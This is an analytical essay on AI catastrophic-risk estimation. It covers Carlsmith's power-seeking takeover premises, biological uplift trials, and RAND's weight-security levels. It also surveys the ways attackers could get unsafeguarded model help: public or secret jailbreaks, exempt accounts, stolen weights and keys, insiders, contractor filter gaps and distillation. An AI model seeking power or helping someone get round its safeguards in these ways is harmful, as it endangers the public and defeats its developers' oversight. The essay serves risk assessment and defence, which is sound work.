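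A panel that estimates one stage at a time and lets a computer multiply the answers avoids the errors people made in the Linda and marble experiments, because nobody has to combine the stages by intuition. Unpacking may still affect its estimates. If the question about a stage lists six ways attackers could fail, the experts will probably give a lower chance of success than if it lists none. An assessor who judges a whole chain in words, as Anthropic did for the black-market jailbreak, is more like the people betting on marbles, so the natural error is to overestimate the chain's probability.

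The experiments therefore give some support to splitting a scenario into stages, but none of them tests Yudkowsky's main claim. Testing it would require people to estimate conditional probabilities for each stage of many real chains, so that researchers could compare the products with how often the outcomes happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems with unintended goals would seize power by 2070 and permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He split this scenario into premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction.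 The table gives the median of their final answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power, and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
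| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note gives no reason, so the increase is not evidence that his method had produced too low a figure. Small changes would be enough to produce the increase, since raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the product.

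Carlsmith warns about most of Yudkowsky's concerns in the report. He says that people may not update enough on earlier premises, that adding premises may lower the final estimate, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He therefore calls his 5% a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

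Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% he got from six premises. If using more stages biased the estimate downward, the three-premise version should have come out higher. But this is a weak test, because he was already used to the longer version and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

One of the reviewers was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that an estimator who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage about 50%. The estimate for n stages then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the structure of the argument more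 than the evidence.

Soares also tested himself, and his quick answers gave a 77% chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69% with six. The difference is in the direction he expected, but it is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. Most of that gap comes from real disagreements about AI. For example, Soares thinks few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith replied that he was considering changing the fifth premise to reflect a stronger link between the two outcomes. Raising it from 40% to 80% would by itself double his total.

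Soares's remedy is to write a chain for the good outcome too. For example, humanity might survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival, although Soares says that these are not his own numbers. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If it had a 30% chance when at least one was missing (an invented figure), its overall chance of survival would rise to about 46%. Leaving out routes to an outcome makes that outcome look less likely, so a chain for survival can overstate the risk and a chain for catastrophe can understate it.

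Carlsmith also argued that some claims do have many separate parts. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, soon after you win the lottery. Multiplying several small probabilities is the right way to judge that claim. An estimator has to work out how many separate uncertainties an argument contains, and cannot rely on a rule about the number of stages.

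### How large the error is

The reviews of Carlsmith's report allow a rough check on one source of error. Nine reviewers other than Carlsmith gave a number for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers first and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2%, twice as much.

The difference arises because reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others, and averaging each premise separately loses this correlation. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) found mostly positive correlations between the reviewers' answers. It suggests that general beliefs, such as how strongly incentives shape what people do, affect a reviewer's answers on several premises at once.

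The gap is larger for the superforecasters. Their medians for the individual stages multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole scenario was 1%. Part of the difference may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Even so, if an assessor published only the stage medians, readers who multiplied them would get one-fifth of the forecasters' own answer.

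These comparisons show that combining a panel's answers stage by stage can lower an estimate by a factor of two or more, but not that the product of each expert's own answers is too low. Most of the reviewers' overall estimates matched the product of their premise probabilities, so they provide no independent check. In one exception, a reviewer whose premise probabilities multiplied to 44% gave an overall estimate of 65%.

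There is limited evidence that step-by-step estimates generally come out too low. *Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that the method systematically underestimates probabilities, mainly because people underestimate how closely the stages are linked. But its author is only 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct, and reports having seen no good evidence from track records.

A standard correction, such as doubling every six-stage estimate, would raise the accurate estimates along with the low ones. An assessor can instead ask each expert for a direct estimate of the whole scenario before showing them the stages, and keep each expert's answers together, as the SaferAI procedure does. The assessor can also ask experts to suppose that the first few stages have all happened, explain what could have caused that, and then estimate the later probabilities again. If the answers rise,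 the original estimate had not fully taken the earlier stages into account.

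## What uplift studies measure and which steps they leave out

Researchers can measure how much a model helps with some stages of a chain. In an uplift study, they give people a task that stands in for part of an attack, let some of them use an AI model, and compare their results with those of a control group. The best-known studies concern biological weapons.

An uplift study estimates one link in the chain: how well people perform once they are willing to try and have the model. The model usually has its safeguards switched off. To turn the result into a risk, an assessor also needs to know:

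- how many people have the education and money to make an attempt
- what share of them would try in a given year
- whether they could get the same help from a model with its safeguards on, or get hold of an unguarded one
- whether they could obtain materials, do the laboratory work and carry out the attack without anyone stopping them
- how many people would die if they succeeded

A laboratory trial covers part of the fourth item. Trials with paid volunteers can't measure intent at all.

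### Anthropic's planning trial

In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, participants scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's threshold for its stronger set of protections was 2.8. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, all of which had critical failures.

The result was below the threshold, but Anthropic gives the 63% score a margin of 13 points either way, and a score of 70% would have reached a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic still applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Users of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, a ratio of 1.70, and Anthropic kept the basic protections for that model.

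The ratio of scores with and without a model doesn't measure how much the model raises the chance of success. Suppose a plan works only if all ten of its parts are right, and the model raises the average share of correct parts from 25% to 63%, a ratio of about 2.5 (the figures are invented). If the parts are independent and equally likely to be right, the chance of a fully correct plan rises from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 100, a ten-thousandfold increase. But if everyone gets the same hard part wrong, the chance of success is zero with or without the model.

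The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. With that score at 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4. If better search tools raised it to 36%, even perfect plans would give a ratio below 2.8. The two scores together are therefore more informative than the ratio alone.

The critical failures offer some reassurance about what people can do in two days, but an attacker could spend months finding and correcting mistakes. A count of failed plans also doesn't show how close any of them came to working. Anthropic accepts that it is hard to estimate real-world help from such results. It is unsure how skilled the attackers would be, it has to test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down) matters.

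Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It reserves this expensive test for weaker models, for which it still has to decide which protections to apply. That makes sense for choosing protections, since the strongest models get the stronger set automatically, but it left the February rating relying on uplift measured with an older model.

The choice of control group also determines whether a trial measures total or marginal help. The AI developer Reflection compared novices using its new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, another developer's model, and gave each participant five hours to write a laboratory plan (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A tie would show only that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, even if both models helped a great deal. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant.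 Reflection also notes that the trial did not measure laboratory skill, access to materials, or whether the plans would work.

### Trials at the computer and in the laboratory

Two larger trials, both published in February 2026, had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and computer-based design tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

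| | Computer trial (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | Completion of all three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) |
| Internet and AI | About 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |
| Ratio | 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The 4.16 is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate. The AI group's accuracy was about 3.5 times the other group's. AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a virology exercise for which the researchers had given everyone the key paper. This suggests that part of the benefit on the other sets came from finding the right information. On many tasks, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them, so people better at using the models might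 have gained more.

Hong and colleagues call their trial, which had 153 participants, the largest and longest of its kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025 that had eight and ten participants, and neither showed a clear effect. The main result of Hong's trial is still imprecise, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

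Other measures from the same trial favour the AI group. Its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

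The same analysis gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together, rather than the 2.9 that cubing the 1.42 would give, perhaps because people who manage one task tend to manage the others too.

The trial left out several stages of a real attempt, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants did each task separately, and some tasks were easier than their real counterparts. The models it used are also well behind those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

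### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How far the laboratory result applies to better models depends partly on why the novices failed. One view is that laboratory work requires skills people learn only through practice, usually alongside someone experienced. Experts interviewed for Righetti's GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), said that new students need months to carry out a procedure even with supervision. Published methods also often fail in a new laboratory until somebody adapts them. If this view is right, a model that writes good instructions removes only a small part of the difficulty.

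Others reply that many of the case studies behind this argument date from the 1980s and 1990s. Methods and equipment have since become simpler, and online videos show much of what students once had to learn in person. Models can also answer questions that virologists thought only people with hands-on experience could answer. Some of the people Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses and resources.

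The laboratory trial partly supports each side. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells by eye, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without AI or a teacher. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This suggests that watching a demonstration can replace some of the practice, but that text is a poor substitute.

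Many more people failed at assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this step. These are errors in knowledge that can be written down, and a better model might not make them. Tacit knowledge therefore explains only part of the gap between results on the computer and results in the laboratory, and some of that gap could close without any improvement in how people learn practical skills.

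*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the laboratory trial, earlier experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped participants grow cells, but almost all of them were novices, so the trial is a weak test of this suggestion.

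### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti estimates the missing terms for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six terms:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try in a year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

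Operational success means overcoming the obstacles outside the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimates it for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, because reviewers pointed out that such people are probably more capable and determined than average.

Righetti then supposes that a trial finds AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a known virus within three months, and that AI also helps people write satisfactory attack plans. With no new safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1.05% estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

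Only about a third of the increase comes directly from the graduates' laboratory results. Multiplying Righetti's central values gives nearly the same totals as the full simulation, and changing them in turn shows what each assumption adds:

| Values changed | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | about 3 times |
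| Twice as many graduates also try | 0.82% | about 5 times |
| Biologists with PhDs and people without degrees also become more capable, and twice as many of the latter try | 1.1% | about 7 times |

An elevenfold rise in the graduates' success only triples the risk because biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. There are far fewer of them than other graduates, but Righetti assumes that they are twenty times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. Trials with novices provide no direct evidence about PhD biologists.

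The assumption that more people would try adds slightly more to the estimated risk than the trial result does. This assumption is plausible, since a weapon that is easier to make would attract more interest, but no uplift study can test it. Righetti warns that leaving out such interactions could greatly understate the total risk.

The length of a trial also matters. Righetti assumes that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles, so about 8% of those who put in a month of work would continue for a year. Forecasters estimate that a graduate has a 0.8% chance of success after three months and a 7% chance after twelve. On these figures, 63% of expected successes come from the few who persist for at least a year. The laboratory trial ended after eight weeks, before most successes would be expected.

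Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were 0.1% a year before the AI improvement and 0.6% after it, similar to Righetti's figures. The similarity is limited support for those figures, because the reviewers had already read them in a draft. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same term that did not overlap.

### Misreading a null result or a large effect

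*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical paper from 2024, found that the science of the time did not support the popular concerns, but it also recommended "whole-chain risk analysis". That recommendation applies to null results too, so the laboratory trial alone does not show that AI adds no biological risk.

The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial is not statistically significant, but the true effect could still raise the risk. In Righetti's model, if graduates became 1.42 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, which is the pooled estimate, and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise by about 8%. At the top of the range, 2.62 times, it would rise by about 31%. With a baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year, these increases would mean about 160 and 620 more deaths. Both are small next to Righetti's scenario, but an assessor who recorded the effect as zero would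 leave them out.

This calculation covers only one group and one stage. A model that gave novices no help in the laboratory could still help them plan, help trained biologists, or persuade more people that an attempt was worthwhile. A null result at one stage supports a low rating for the whole chain only if the assessor has separate evidence that those effects are small, or if that stage blocks nearly every attempt and will keep doing so.

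A large effect is just as easy to overinterpret. Multiplying the baseline risk by the 4.16 from the computer trial assumes that answering biology questions is the only thing that decides whether an attack happens and succeeds. If the extra knowledge improved graduates' laboratory success by no more than the pooled estimate, the risk would rise by 8% instead of 316%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. Most uplift studies assume access, and this finding is evidence about it. But the participants were answering test questions, and someone asking for help with an actual weapon might meet more refusals, so the figure can't be used as the probability that an attacker gets access.

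### Forecasts that assume a capability

Researchers have also asked experts directly how high the risk would be if AI reached a particular level. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, summarises the experts' median answers:

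| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows suggest that the experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the middle two rows, they gave a slightly lower risk for enabling half of non-experts to make a virus than for doing well on a test, even though the former is a much more direct step towards an attack. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the experts had not settled on how a test score relates to practical ability.

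Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute checked the test results. It was also one of the models available in the laboratory trial that summer. Experts had associated this level of capability with a fivefold increase in risk, yet novices with access to the model did no better at the core tasks.

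This doesn't refute the forecast, which covers other people, other routes and a later year. But an assessor shouldn't simply replace 0.3% with 1.5% now that AI has met the condition. Experts who imagine AI passing a test years earlier than expected may also imagine faster progress in everything else, in which case their estimate includes the risk from that progress too.

A condition closer to the physical work should give a more useful forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it, both far above the actual rates. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from those rates, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median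 estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The median risk forecast rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. In Righetti's model, a fivefold rise in graduates' laboratory success, with nothing else changed, increases the risk about 1.8 times. The two approaches agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because Righetti is also an author of the laboratory trial and the 2025 forecasting study.

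The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. There is no simple way to correct such predictions, because past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. People expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did.

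## Scenarios that require stolen weights or insider access

Most uplift studies assume that the attacker already has a model without safeguards. A real attacker would first have to get one or bypass the safeguards on the public model. If a risk is rated low because this step is difficult, an assessor judging the rating needs to know who could steal the weights and whether an attacker would need to steal them.

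### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, sets out a widely used scale for the security of model weights. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill, money and time, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer reaches a level if it could probably stop most attacks by the matching class and by every weaker one.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Largest operation in that class |
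|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some knowledge of security, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

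Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report co-written by the security company's chief executive. According to the summary, the report identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates. An employee may have little hacking skill but already has access that outsiders might spend months trying to get. A state can also recruit an employee and support the operation with its own resources.

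Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 requires protection against criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against employees who can get access to the weights. SL3 does not exclude those employees, so a developer could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

A security level doesn't give the probability of theft, which also depends on how many groups try. Suppose ten criminal groups and two states each attack a developer once in a year (figures in this and later worked examples are invented unless a source is named). Each criminal group has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and each state has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one theft is then about 39%. An assessor who left out the two states would get about 5%. Even at 39%, theft would still be very challenging for most attackers, since each of the ten criminal groups would almost certainly fail.

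### Eight ways to get sustained help

Anthropic's February report assumes that a novice making a known biological weapon would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. It lists eight ways to get that much help from the models under Anthropic's stronger protections.

| How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's judgement in February |
|---|---|
| Uses a publicly known jailbreak that works across the whole subject | The likeliest way, but such jailbreaks are rare |
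| Discovers a jailbreak | Plausible, but long searches find few, and most of those make the model less capable |
| Gets a secret jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely |
| Exploits an account that is exempt from the filters | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| Steals the weights | Very challenging for the majority of attackers |
| Uses a copy that someone else stole and distributed | Unlikely |
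| Redacted | Redacted |
| Asks questions that look harmless | Unlikely |

The secret jailbreak is the only scenario for which Anthropic lists several conditions that would all have to be met. It gives no such list for direct theft, and says only that it considers theft less likely than the use of a public jailbreak.

In 2025 Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none in at least the previous six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those its own testers found. An attacker who needs months of help can't do much with a jailbreak that works for a day, unless a single session is enough to produce a usable plan. Anthropic admits it isn't confident about this.

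Theft does not have the same limit. Someone with a copy of the weights can query the model as often as they like for as long as they keep the copy, so one successful theft provides all the access the scenario requires.

### Whether the rating counts states and insiders

The rating covers weapons made by individuals and small groups with limited resources, so a state that stole the weights for its own use would fall outside it. Leaving out theft by states therefore has little effect on the rating when the thief also makes the weapon.

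It matters more when one party steals the weights and another uses them. Anthropic calls this unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and because the thief would have to make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. The first reason holds only for attackers that the company's security can stop, so for a state, the low likelihood rating has to depend on the second.

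Insiders matter in both cases. Even a small group with little money could include someone who works for the developer. Such a person does not appear in any of the seven published judgements, but might appear in the redacted one. The rating therefore seems to account for states only through the low chance that a stolen model would spread, and to leave out insiders with access to the weights.

That omission may be harmless. Suppose 200 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 2%. If internal controls stop nine attempts in ten, the chance of a theft is 0.2%. Suppose also that one thief in five would publish the model, and that a published model has a 2% chance of leading to a successful attack within the year. The probability of the whole route is then about 1 in 125,000, far below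 the 1 in 10,000 that marks the top of "very low" on the invented scale.

An assessor has to make the estimate to reach that conclusion. More people have access as the company grows, and a political dispute or layoffs could give several employees a motive at the same time.

The controls in this calculation deserve some credit even though Anthropic doesn't promise that they would stop a determined insider. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and limits on data transfer make copying files of several terabytes slower and more conspicuous. "Out of scope" means that Anthropic makes no claim about an attacker, so assuming that every such attacker would succeed would overstate the risk.

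### Evidence on the chance of theft

The latest outside evidence is a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026. It describes a finding that OpenAI and Anthropic lack sufficient protection against sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said they were "not even fully" at that level.

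Reuters could not verify the story, and Anthropic disputes how it describes the assessments. Anthropic also says that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection because outsiders may not know about some of the controls, though they may also not know about some of the weaknesses. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain, but doesn't show that it is too low.

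The vulnerability to states is unsurprising because Anthropic's reports place the best-equipped state attackers out of scope. The description "just below" SL3 matters more for a rating. A developer below SL3 may not be able to stop a criminal syndicate or an insider, and Anthropic's February argument depends on its ability to stop criminals. If the shortfall concerns only insiders, the argument about criminals still holds. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the shortfall also concerns criminals.

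In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker made an earlier and slightly more favourable guess that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that no public information confirmed this.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA in response. This suggests that a state espionage attempt is likely, and that defences may improve.

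AI models can also help attackers. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes an AI-assisted break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme. The hackers did not steal weights, but a hostile group could use the same kind of help.

There are also confirmed cases of people misusing access they already had. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, though the case did not involve model weights. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta had shared that model far more widely than developers now share their best ones. Both cases still show that getting material from an authorised person can be easier than breaking in.

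A lack of known thefts from a particular company would be only weak evidence that its security works. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts a similar argument that Anthropic made in August about outsiders hijacking AI agents that are exempt from its biological filters. Anthropic reasoned that if hijacking were easy, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and it knew of no significant operation that did so. This reasoning is weaker for model theft, because a state that stole a model to gain an advantage would try to hide the theft, while criminals who resell stolen computing need customers and tend to attract notice.

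Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons given in its August report and summarised by rud.is. The company keeps adding computing sites, and their security varies. AI models' abilities are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic closes other ways of getting help from a model without safeguards, such as exploiting weak checks on customers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

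Because of the third reason, an assessor who lowers the estimate for jailbreaks after filters improve should also reconsider the estimate for theft.

The weights have also become more valuable. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but broader filters, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the restricted model. thezvi adds that it would be "extremely bad" to lose Model 2, a more capable system that Anthropic uses only internally, and criticises the company for still applying ASL-3 precautions.

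### Contractors who already had access

In Anthropic's largest known failure to control access, traffic from contractors who rated and tested its models went unfiltered. No theft was involved. According to The Next Web, the contractors had 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. That is about 2,700 for each of the roughly 50,000 contractors, far more than the dozens of questions in Anthropic's own scenario.

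In February, Anthropic knew of up to 10,000 exempt users at one life-sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, as well as government staff with security clearances. It had vetted the commercial customers involved and was monitoring for leaks of their access keys. It did not know about a group of contractors about five times as large. The contractors' employers had vetted them, but Anthropic said many of these firms could not have screened out the small-scale attackers in its scenario. It added that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

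The same software setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had to search the original conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 checked everything the human users had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers in order to test a model.
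- 62 came from other contractor work.

Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence about an attacker who took a red-teaming job, which Anthropic says would have been enough to get access. The attacker's questions would look like any other red-teamer's. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed it 92% of the time.

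Finding no misuse is also weak evidence that the access was safe. Suppose one person in 100 million would make a serious attempt at a biological weapon. A random group of 50,000 people would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a person, so a review would almost always find nothing, however easy misuse had been. The main danger was that someone might seek out the job to get the access, which a calculation based on random people leaves out.

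Anthropic raised its February rating because that assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also said the discovery had made it think other similar gaps were more likely. This may matter more than the contractors themselves, because a company that has found one unknown opening after eleven months should raise its estimate of how many others it has missed, even if nobody exploited the first. thezvi similarly says that if someone claimed to have got around the filters, there would be a good chance they had avoided them entirely rather than used a jailbreak.

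In a second incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological content. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

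These contractors had authorised access to some of the developer's systems, so they were insiders in the ordinary sense. But they fall outside Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders because they could not reach the weights. An assessment that counts only people who could steal the model as insiders will therefore overlook others who can use it.

Anthropic could respond to both failures by canceling the key, turning the filters back on, and reading what people had asked. If somebody steals the weights, the developer can't switch off the copy or see how the thief uses it. A company that hosts a stolen model for the public might obey a legal demand to remove it, but people who have downloaded the files can keep them.

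### When an attacker can download a similar model

Stealing a model's weights gives attackers little if they can already get an equally useful model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to run, and multipliercg notes in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that most known frontier models from China are open-weight.

How close these models come depends on the task. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos could do in hacking. They cited work by the security firm AISLE on several of the software flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. By August, rud.is judged the open-weight GLM 5.3 to be as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. These judgements are about cyber attacks, and an open model that matches a closed one at finding software flaws may still be worse at guiding laboratory work.

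Companies can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to three US security agencies, AI companies based in China are doing this to American frontier models. If such a company publishes its model, some of the original's dangerous abilities may become available to everyone, without the original's safeguards.

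Anthropic treats distillation as a serious attack when it involves about 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk areas such as biology and hacking. It tested its defences by training models on answers from its own products. The defences clearly reduced the benefit of this training for coding and hacking tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. In August the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. An assessor who relies on weights being hard to steal should therefore also check the risk from distillation.

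The marginal risk from stolen weights depends on how long open models take to catch up. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance of a successful attack in each year that a thief holds a copy. With no substitute available, the theft would add about 2% over five years. If an equally useful open model appears after eight months, the theft adds only about 0.27%, roughly one-seventh as much, because attackers could use the open model after that.

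The same event increases the total risk. In the first example, the chance of an attack was 1 in 5,000 a year because a thief had only a 5% chance of getting the weights. If the group can download a comparable model, that precondition is already met and the chance rises to 1 in 250 a year. So even when the total risk has risen, a developer can truthfully report that its own contribution has fallen.

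Neither of Anthropic's two ratings would show this. The marginal rating leaves out the risk from other developers, and the "absolute" rating assumes that they all behave like Anthropic, in which case nobody would publish the weights of a dangerous model. Showing the total current risk, including the risk from open-weight models, would require a third figure.

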